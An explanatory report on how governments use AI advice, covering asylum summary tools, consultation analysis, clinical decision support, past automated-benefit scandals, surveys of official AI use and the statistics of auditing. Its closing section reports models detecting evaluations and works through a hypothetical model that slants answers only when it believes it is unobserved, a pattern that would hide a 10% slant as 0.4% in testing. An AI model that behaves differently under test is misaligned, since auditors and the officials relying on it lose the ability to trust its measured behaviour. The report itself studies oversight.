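The 23 minutes saved are about a third of the time decision-makers otherwise spent reviewing a transcript. But specialists had read every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore measured how decision-makers work with summaries that specialists have already approved, and the time saved excludes the specialists' time. It did not test whether a busy decision-maker would have noticed the problems in the summaries that were removed.

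The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar share met its quality standard, but it did not publish the sample size. Even a review of all 429 cases in the summary pilot could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points if about half the decisions met the standard. To find out whether users relied too much on the summaries, the Home Office interviewed 11 of them, and none thought that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, since people often misjudge their own reliance, and the Californian caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

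The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that it had chosen the offices for their availability and that users had reported their own times. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards.

### Three summaries in a thousand

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool by July 2025 and the summary tool by late April 2026. In October 2026 Open Rights Group published the results of a six-month investigation into both. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend the tools, but much of its evidence comes from the government. It used ministers' answers to written questions from two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, as well as freedom-of-information responses and letters from the ministers Alex Norris and Anna Turley.

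Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries that the tool produced between April and July, and reported that these checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had. Even at the pilot's 9% rate, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, and experts who read three of the 1,000 would usually miss them all. Checking a small share of a large total can be enough to estimate the error rate, but it cannot protect individual applicants. In the pilot, experts removed bad summaries before anyone used them. Now the decision-maker has to catch them.

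Ministers reply that decision-makers do not depend on the summary. In his April answers to Parliament, Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. He added that experts were still testing the search tool, that staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox, and that the department logs questions put to the tool so that others can audit them. The summary tool had only just gone live, and the Home Office said its arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". In October a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department would publish new evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED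 Reports* (2026).

In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing whose lead author works for Open Rights Group, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's text against the original. This does not quite contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. But reading all 50 pages as carefully as before would use up the 23 minutes saved. Users in the pilot may have saved time because they treated the summary as a reminder. A caseworker who conducted the interview may remember an arrest that the summary leaves out, and so can skim the transcript safely, but a colleague who takes over the case can't.

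### The conditions under which people check

John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the work of these decision-makers in the second half of 2025, before most of them had the summary tool. His report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), describes an organisation in which careful checking was already difficult. Of 252 decision-makers who answered a survey, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months. The inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%.

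AI did not cause these problems, since the share of satisfactory decisions was even lower, at 45%, in the year to March 2024, before the pilots began. The low starting point is a reason to want better tools, because a decision-maker with a few months' experience may gain a lot from quick access to country information. But it also makes the rule that staff must read everything less reassuring, because an official who is behind on a target has a reason to read a good summary instead of the transcript.

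Officials also learned little from their mistakes, because after a change of computer system the Home Office could no longer tell its decision-making units how appeals had turned out. If a tribunal found that a decision-maker had overlooked an arrest, the decision-maker might never hear about it. A fix was due by the end of 2025. Until it worked, nobody could easily trace a lost appeal to a bad answer from the search tool.

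Tuckett found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. Of the 138 decision-makers who gave an opinion in the survey, about half agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office does not allow. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. A department that evaluates only its approved tools may therefore miss some of the AI advice its officials receive.

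An independent evaluation would help settle the dispute over the summaries. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but would not confirm which topics it was considering. In June the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office was entitled to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots.

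### Why a public consultation is easier to check

Consult, the British government's consultation tool, was first used live on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It sorted more than 2,000 responses to six questions into themes, and *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* (Say, 2025) reported that its results were nearly identical to those of human analysts. It was then tested on a much larger set, the 50,000 or more responses to an independent commission's review of the water sector.

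Consult sorted the roughly 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have reread them all. Checking a sample was enough, because the commission only wanted to know which concerns came up and roughly how often. Putting 200 of the 50,000 responses under the wrong heading would hardly change the totals, but if the asylum tool omits a crucial fact from 200 of 50,000 interviews, 200 people may lose their claims.

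Checking a single label is also easier than checking an asylum summary. An analyst can read one paragraph about sewage in a river and quickly see whether "pollution" is a fair label for it, but a decision-maker has to read the whole transcript to find an omission in a summary. Once a checker corrects a label, the error has no lasting effect on anyone, whereas an asylum applicant may wait months for an appeal.

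The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes Consult as at least as accurate as people, but the figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult could match either group, whereas each group could match only the other. A fairer comparison would show how often a third group of experts agreed with at least one of the first two. The 55% figure also shows that many responses have no single correct label.

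A tool that sorts and counts consultation responses correctly can still hide an important one. One engineer's letter about a failing treatment works may deserve more attention than a thousand copies of a campaign email, but the tool could put it in a category that no minister reads. Officials can reduce this risk by asking for the responses that fit no theme, as well as for the most common themes.

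### A warning light in Nairobi's clinics

The asylum tools supply information before an official decides. An AI adviser can also check a professional's choice afterwards and interrupt only if something looks wrong. Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a system of this kind called AI Consult, which is unrelated to the British tool.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes two systems that Penda had tried earlier. The first used decision trees to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions, but fixed rules could not handle the variety of cases they saw. The second, an early LLM assistant, improved care somewhat, but Penda concluded that advice had to arrive at the right moments without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

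The new version runs in the background of the electronic patient record. When a clinician has recorded the symptoms, chosen a diagnosis or prescribed a treatment, the software sends the notes to an OpenAI model. A green light means the model found no problems, and a yellow light means it made a suggestion the clinician may ignore. A red light opens a warning that the clinician must read before going on but may still reject.

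The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors assessed the records of a random sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and Korom and colleagues estimated that it could avoid diagnostic errors in 22,000 of them (roughly 5.5%) and treatment errors in 29,000 (roughly 7%).

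Clinicians at first left many red warnings unresolved. The share left unresolved fell substantially only after Penda had colleagues coach them and began to monitor how they used the tool. Over time, clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from it. The design may have encouraged this, because each clinician had to make a judgment before seeing the AI's feedback.

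OpenAI's researchers worked on the study with Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. The assessors judged written records, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes. When Penda followed up with patients, slightly fewer in the AI group said they were no better, but the difference was not statistically significant. PATH, a global health organisation, began a randomised trial at Penda in 2025 to measure the effect on patients' health directly.

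A benefits office could copy the design. A caseworker would enter a provisional decision, and the system would warn them only if the decision conflicted with the rules or the file. The system would miss mistakes that depend on facts the caseworker never recorded, but it would keep a record of which decisions changed after a warning.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

The Kenyan clinicians seem to have learned from their adviser, but professionals may also lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI system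 that marks suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

After that, the centres used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
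| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in examinations without AI was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

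Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had ever used AI. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

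Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower share than they had found unaided a few months earlier, which makes the results harder to interpret. If AI normally helps doctors see more, this suggests that something else had changed at the centres, such as the workload or the patients. The doctors may also have lost skill, with AI making up for only part of the loss. A stronger test would assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI.

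The Polish doctors might also have kept the skill but lost the habit of searching the screen actively, because they expected a coloured box to appear around a growth. If so, they could recover within a few weeks of working without the system. The difference would matter to a department whose AI system failed for a day. Officials who had only lost a habit could still decide claims, perhaps slowly, but those who had never learned the rules could not. An office could measure the problem in advance by having staff decide a few randomly chosen claims each month without AI.

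### Errors that people noticed and could not stop

Governments had serious trouble with automated decisions long before they used LLMs. Some of these systems left people so little to do that their output could hardly be called advice. In most of the older systems, though, somebody noticed the error early.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first six months and then claimed benefits while earning nothing. The system would average this to A$500 a fortnight and treat the student as having concealed that amount in every fortnight of the claim. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

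The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's income averaging did not comply with the law. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips when the figures did not match, but the scheme made benefit recipients responsible for proving that the computer's figures were wrong. From 2017, members of a review tribunal also ruled that debts based on averaging were invalid. An appeal might have produced a public precedent, but the department did not appeal and kept applying the method to everyone else.

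Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to search unemployment claims for signs of fraud. If an employer's records differed from a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. Where staff had played some part, close to half of the findings were wrong, so their involvement evidently did not ensure that anyone had checked the facts.

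In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, too, officials reviewed the applications that the tax authority's algorithm had scored as risky, but the system did not show them why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). That left them little basis for dismissing a suspicion. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on the memo. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court also accepted the authority's view that a small irregularity could justify reclaiming the whole benefit.

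Better software alone would not have solved these problems. The Australian and Dutch lawyers understood what was wrong but could not stop it, and the people who could had budgets or policies to defend. Claimants knew the accusations against them were false, but each saw only their own case, and officials could assume that a single complaint was an exception. Someone with access to all the complaints could have recognised the pattern, which is an argument for collecting appeals and reporting them to people outside the office that made the decisions.

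American judges can easily reject a machine's advice, and often do. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges frequently overrode the recommendation linked to the score. Releases increased only slightly and then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

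Rejecting a score can be right if the judge knows something that the formula does not, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Banning overrides would lose the judgment of that 10%, but a court that allows them would do better to tell each judge how their own overrides have turned out.

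### Invented references in a government report

AI advice can also reach officials through consultants they pay for independent expertise. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations, a sensitive subject so soon after Robodebt.

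Christopher Rudge, a specialist in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. The report also included an invented quotation attributed to the court judgment in a Robodebt case. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, the model also used in Britain's asylum tools. Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee.

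Anyone could have found these errors by spending a minute or two looking up each reference. Deloitte had people to review the report and the department had people to receive it, but each organisation may have assumed that the other had checked. A long list of references may also have made checking seem less necessary, much as many participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened the sources beside an LLM's answer. Rudge knew his colleague's work well enough to find the title implausible, which required no general suspicion of AI.

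The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. This may be true, since consultants can reach a sound conclusion from interviews and system records and add the references later. In that case, the references provided little support for the conclusion, and a reader who trusted them would have been misled about its basis. Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to prove, so they probably make up a large share of the cases that become public. If the model had cited a real judgment correctly but misrepresented what it said, an outsider would have had to read the judgment to discover the error.

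### Did a chatbot write the tariff formula?

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from almost every country. Within hours, people on social media claimed that his officials had got the formula for the tariffs from a chatbot. Nobody has proved this, and the evidence is much weaker than it may look.

The writer James Surowiecki worked out the method from the published rates. For each country, officials had divided the US trade deficit in goods by US goods imports, then halved the result, with a minimum rate of 10%. The United States imported about $28 billion of goods from Indonesia in 2024 and had a deficit of about $18 billion. Eighteen divided by 28 is about 64%, and half of that is 32%, the rate Trump announced for Indonesia.

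Users then asked chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs that would eliminate trade deficits, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave similar formulas. But anyone who wants a simple tariff based on the deficit is likely to divide it by imports, so a person could have arrived at the formula without help. Chatbots that could search the web might also have found reports of the formula officials had just announced. The resemblance shows that a chatbot could have supplied the method, but establishing that one did would require a record of the officials' prompts or testimony from someone involved.

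The US Trade Representative's office published its own account, with a more elaborate equation and references to economic research. The equation divides the deficit by the product of imports and two other numbers. The first, 4, is how strongly imports respond to their price, and the second, 0.25, is the share of a tariff passed on to import prices. Since 4 × 0.25 = 1, the two numbers cancel out and leave Surowiecki's formula.

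Economists soon disputed the second number. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the research supported a value of about 0.95 instead of 0.25, which would have cut the calculated tariffs to just over a quarter of their size. Indonesia's would have fallen from 32% to about 8%, so the 10% minimum would have applied. Alberto Cavallo, an economist whose work the office had cited, also said his research pointed to a much higher value. Officials could have asked him before the announcement, whether a person or an AI system had suggested the formula.

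## Surveys, disclosures and audits: which systems officials use and who can inspect them

Outsiders would need a record of what officials typed to establish whether a chatbot suggested the tariff formula, but they rarely see such records. They rely mostly on surveys of public servants, ministers' remarks and the lists of tools that governments publish.

### How many public servants use AI

Estimates of the share of officials who use AI range from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. The highest estimate comes from Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey in ten countries. The British government first asked about AI in its annual survey of civil servants in autumn 2025, according to Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026). The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University,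 describes a survey of civil servants in twelve American states. Apolitical, which trains public servants, describes surveys that the city of Boston ran among its own staff.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Uses AI | 74% |
| Dunton | 343,961 British civil servants | AI saves at least an hour a week | 27% |
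| Hoover Institution | More than 1,000 civil servants in twelve US states | Uses generative AI for work | About 25% |
| Hoover Institution | The same people | Uses it at least once a week | About 17% |
| Apolitical | Boston city employees | Has tried generative AI | About 60% |
| Apolitical | Boston city employees | Uses it regularly at work | About 25% |

The wording of the question matters. In Boston, the share of staff more than halves when the question changes from trying AI to using it regularly. The British question is stricter still, because someone who uses a chatbot every day and saves 40 minutes a week has to answer no. The British survey is by far the largest, but it relies on people's own estimates of the time they save. Public First's sample averages about 330 people per country, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points for each country.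 The survey's sponsor also sells AI to governments.

Reported time savings from AI vary widely between government offices. In Britain, 57% of staff at the science and technology department and at least half of those at the Treasury reported saving an hour a week, compared with 22% at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. If time saved is a fair guide to use, AI advice is more common among officials who work on policy than among those who handle individual claims. Answers about policy also tend to be harder to check.

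Some of this use takes place without permission. Thomson Reuters reports that about 27% of government professionals admit to using AI tools that their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals in all fields. In workplaces that provide few approved tools, Public First found that 64% of enthusiastic AI users used personal logins and 70% had used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. Public First's figures cover only this group, so they do not apply to public servants in general.

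A ban on unapproved tools is also hard to enforce. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports David Black's remark that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones.

All these figures measure use rather than reliance. They count an official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email the same as one who copies its recommendation into a refusal letter. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring the quality of advice. It reports that more than 40% of surveyed British public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs had encountered errors at work caused by generative AI, though respondents could report only the errors they had noticed.

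### Why people misreport their use

Officials who break the rules by using a personal AI account have a reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey, while those whose managers are promoting AI have a reason to exaggerate their use. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, note that surveys within the same setting have produced estimates up to 40 percentage points apart. They asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI, on the theory that people are franker about others, and found a significant gap between the two.

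The gap may overstate the problem, because students may notice the classmates who use AI and forget those who don't. Students also face different rules from civil servants. Still, the study is a good reason to treat the 27% who admit to unapproved use as a minimum.

Survey researchers can ask embarrassing questions using a method that goes back to a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner. In one version, each official tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they have used a personal chatbot account for work. A "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone, because the coin may have determined it. Suppose 640 of 1,000 officials say yes. About 500 of them did so because of the coin, so about 140 of the other 500, or 28%, are admitting to it. The margin of error is about six points either way, roughly twice that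 of a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

### What ministers disclose

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, especially Claude. He gives the chatbot his unsorted thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and then starts again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär.

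Wildberger and his ministry may both be telling the truth as they see it. If he uses a private account and regards these sessions as thinking aloud, the ministry may have no record of them and may not count them as official. But a digital minister who spends an hour with a chatbot organising his thoughts about digital policy uses the results in his work. The public therefore learns from the denial what the ministry counts as official business, but very little about whether a chatbot influences the minister.

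The same uncertainty applies to the British ministers who do not use chatbots for ministerial business. Tech.eu reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, uses ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has said she uses AI "personally rather than at work".

Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, is one of the few ministers whose AI prompts the public has seen. After a request from New Scientist, the government released seven questions he had put to ChatGPT. Among other things, he asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The second question could matter for policy, because a minister who accepts a chatbot's list of causes also narrows the remedies he considers. The prompts don't show whether Kyle accepted ChatGPT's answer.

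AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected later requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious". The refusals protect officials from scrutiny, but one practical argument for them is the time needed to remove personal information. Redbox, a government chatbot, handled 30,000 messages a week in 2025. At a minute per message, checking a week's messages would take 500 hours, while a request for a random sample of 300 would take five hours.

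Politicians sometimes volunteer that they have used AI. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension law his government had agreed on, and that its suggestions were astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He did not name the tool.

### What the registers leave out

Governments also publish registers of their AI systems. Germany has a "marketplace of AI opportunities", Switzerland's centre for AI expertise keeps a project database, and Britain publishes algorithmic transparency records. AlgorithmWatch could use these to find out which tools governments had bought or built without asking them. But the registers don't list every tool. Swiss newspapers have repeatedly covered GovGPT, a chatbot for the federal administration, but AlgorithmWatch found no mention of it on government websites.

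Parliamentary questions do not always fill the gaps. When members of Die Linke, a left-wing party, asked the German government about its use of AI, the government replied in October 2025 mostly by referring them to material it had already published, including the marketplace.

Registers may give a chatbot's purpose and even its number of users, but none records what officials asked it, what it replied, which decisions the replies informed or how often officials rejected them. An entry for a chatbot that officials use only for spelling could therefore look much like one for a chatbot that settles most of their cases. Registers also don't cover a minister's use of Claude at home.

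### The models behind the tools

Different tools often run on the same few models, so the number of tools in a register is a poor measure of how widely a government has spread its risks. In Britain, the consultation tool Consult runs on GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. Both of the Home Office's asylum tools also run on it. A fault in GPT-4o could therefore affect tasks as different as analysing a water consultation and summarising an asylum interview.

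| Country | Government tool or contract | Model or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Consult and two asylum tools | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Britain | Redbox, now retired | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Britain | Cabinet Office's replacement for Redbox | Gemini (Google) |
| Britain | Licences for 2,500 civil servants at the Ministry of Justice | ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) |
| Switzerland | GovGPT | Llama (Meta) |
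| United States | State Department's internal chatbot | OpenAI, previously Anthropic |
| United States | Pentagon contracts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI |

Germany has tried to avoid depending on American companies, and the federal guidelines on AI treat this as part of "digital sovereignty". Baden-Württemberg has its own assistant, F13, and Hamburg has LLMoin. But the digital minister prefers Claude, which suggests that such a policy has limits, because officials can consult an American model whatever their government buys.

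Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the market and adding up the results. One divided by this sum is the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Suppose officials make the same number of decisions with each of five tools, but three of the tools run on one model and the other two each run on their own model. The models' shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the squares add up to 0.44, and 1/0.44 is about 2.3. The five tools are therefore equivalent to about 2.3 equally used models, or fewer if different models make the same mistakes. Nobody can do this calculation for a real government, because it requires knowing how many decisions depend on each model.

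Redbox shows how a government can unintentionally lose control of its tools. The British government built it by adding its own software around commercial models, with help from the consulting firm Accenture. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who each sent about five messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft had made a version of its Copilot assistant free to many departments. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini and the Ministry of Justice to ChatGPT.

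The change did not necessarily make departments more likely to make the same errors, since those that once shared Redbox now use products from several companies. But it did shift some control from government to those companies. A government that runs its own software around the models can replace the model, decide which instructions accompany every question and keep the logs in a form that suits an auditor. A department that buys a finished product has to negotiate for these things, and one that gets the product free has little leverage.

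### Would open or public models help?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, which GovGPT uses. A government can run such a model on its own computers, as Colorado's labour department did in its unemployment insurance trial. It can then keep using the same version indefinitely, so the supplier cannot suddenly withdraw or alter it. University researchers can also download that version and test it without asking the supplier.

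Open weights do little to prevent shared errors. If ten governments use the same downloaded model, they share its mistakes, and an unchanging version keeps those mistakes until somebody replaces it. The weights are billions of numbers, so publishing them does not reveal why a model favours one answer or what its developer trained it on. Open models may also perform worse, as the three Llama models in the Romanian test of law proposals scored well below the best commercial ones.

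A public body could go further and train a model itself, which would also let it show auditors the training data. That would put the model under public control, but the people who trained it would then have the influence that a company has now. Whether this is an improvement depends on who can inspect their work, because a ministry that keeps its model secret is no easier to audit than OpenAI.

### Auditing one decision

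An audit can examine a single decision, a tool across many decisions, or the model the tool runs on. Each kind requires different access and leaves different questions unanswered.

| Object of the audit | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can establish | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | The prompt, the answer, the official's edits and the case file | Whether AI advice affected this decision | A mistake that recurs in other offices |
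| A deployed tool | A random sample of real cases, with the right answers | How often the tool is wrong in practice | Rare errors, or a slant confined to a few cases |
| The underlying model | The developer's systems, records and staff | Whether the developer's safeguards work | What officials do with the answers |

Suppose a rejected asylum applicant appeals because the decision-maker overlooked her brother's arrest. To tell whether the AI summary omitted the arrest or the decision-maker missed it, an auditor needs the transcript and the summary as well as the final letter. The auditor also needs to know which version of the model was used, since a later version may produce a different summary from the same prompt.

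An official's edits to AI drafts are useful evidence of reliance. An official who has sent 200 drafts unchanged may have received 200 good drafts, or may have stopped reading them. An auditor can compare that official with colleagues who received similar drafts, or look at what the official did with drafts that turned out to be wrong.

AlgorithmWatch points out that reviews of individual cases cannot reveal collective errors, so someone also has to compare records across users. Keeping complete records may drive some officials to use the chatbots on their phones instead, especially if they fear that journalists will read their clumsy questions. An office could reduce this risk by letting auditors read the prompts while keeping most of them from publication, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

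### How many checks are enough

To find out how often a tool is wrong, an office can check a random sample of its answers. If the tool errs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An auditor who finds no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, every error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains plausible is

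*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the auditor can rule out error rates above 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time.

How much an auditor can learn depends on how many answers they check. The share checked hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of the total. The Home Office's experts checked 0.3% of asylum summaries. An office learns more from checking that share when the tool has produced more answers, because the sample is then larger.

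| Answers produced | Answers checked (0.3%) | Highest plausible error rate if every check is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A minister who tells parliament that experts check 0.3%, or even 5%, of a tool's output has therefore left out the figure that matters.

In practice, checks usually find some errors. One error in 300 checks gives a best estimate of 0.33%, but rates up to about 1.6% remain plausible. Three errors raise that limit to about 2.6%. Checkers also make mistakes. If they detect only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 checks rules out error rates above about 1.2% instead of 1%.

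A low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 300 claims will contain about three of theirs. Even if checks find no errors in those three, the group's error rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. An office that suspects a problem with self-employed claimants has to check 300 of their claims separately. It might do better to check fewer ordinary claims and more unusual ones, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

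Finding out whether officials catch the tool's errors takes even larger samples. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 300 checks will turn up about 15 wrong answers. If officials caught nine of those, the best estimate would be that they catch 60% of errors, but anything from about 32% to 84% would be plausible. An office could learn more, without harming any claimants, by asking staff to decide practice cases with planted errors.

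A sample of checked answers also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. An office that checks 50 answers a week needs six weeks to reach 300. If the model changes every four weeks, the office never gets beyond 200 checks of the same version and can at best rule out error rates above 1.5%. It can combine results from several versions only by assuming that the versions are equally accurate, which the checks were supposed to establish.

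### Auditing the model itself

A benefits office can learn from its own records that a chatbot is often wrong about deductions, but those records won't show whether someone has trained a hidden preference into it. To find that out, an auditor needs access to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "assurance levels", from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper, auditors should have deep but secure access to non-public information, and should also examine how companies use AI internally and make safety decisions.

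Companies have so far allowed much less. Fortune (2026) describes the lowest of the four levels as outside testing with limited access, similar to what AI companies already arrange. An outsider who can only send questions to a model has about the same access as an ordinary user, and could easily miss a bias towards one defence contractor.

Developers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about inspection, because anyone who can examine a model closely may also be able to steal it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses this conflict between inspection and security. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has begun to allow at least some form of evaluators embedded in the company.

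An audit of a model also covers only the version that the auditor tested. A developer may release a new version a month later, and a department may add its own instructions that the auditor never saw. A certificate based on the audit may then no longer apply to the system that officials use. Continuous auditing would solve part of this problem, but an auditor who is always present can become dependent on the company's goodwill, and probably on its fees.

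### Models that suspect a test

AI models are also hard to audit because a model may detect that it is being tested. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, presented evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

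In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model's ability to identify likely tests distorts an audit only if it changes the model's answers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model slants 10% of its answers in normal use but none when it identifies a question as a likely test. If it identifies 96% of test questions this way, a set of 1,000 includes only 40 that it answers as it normally would. The auditor can expect to find about four slanted answers and will estimate the rate at 0.4% instead of 10%.

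Nobody has shown that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and the effect of test awareness on its behaviour is largely unknown. In its own audits, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Test awareness may even make models behave worse in tests than in real work. OpenAI found that models with a stronger tendency to reason about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

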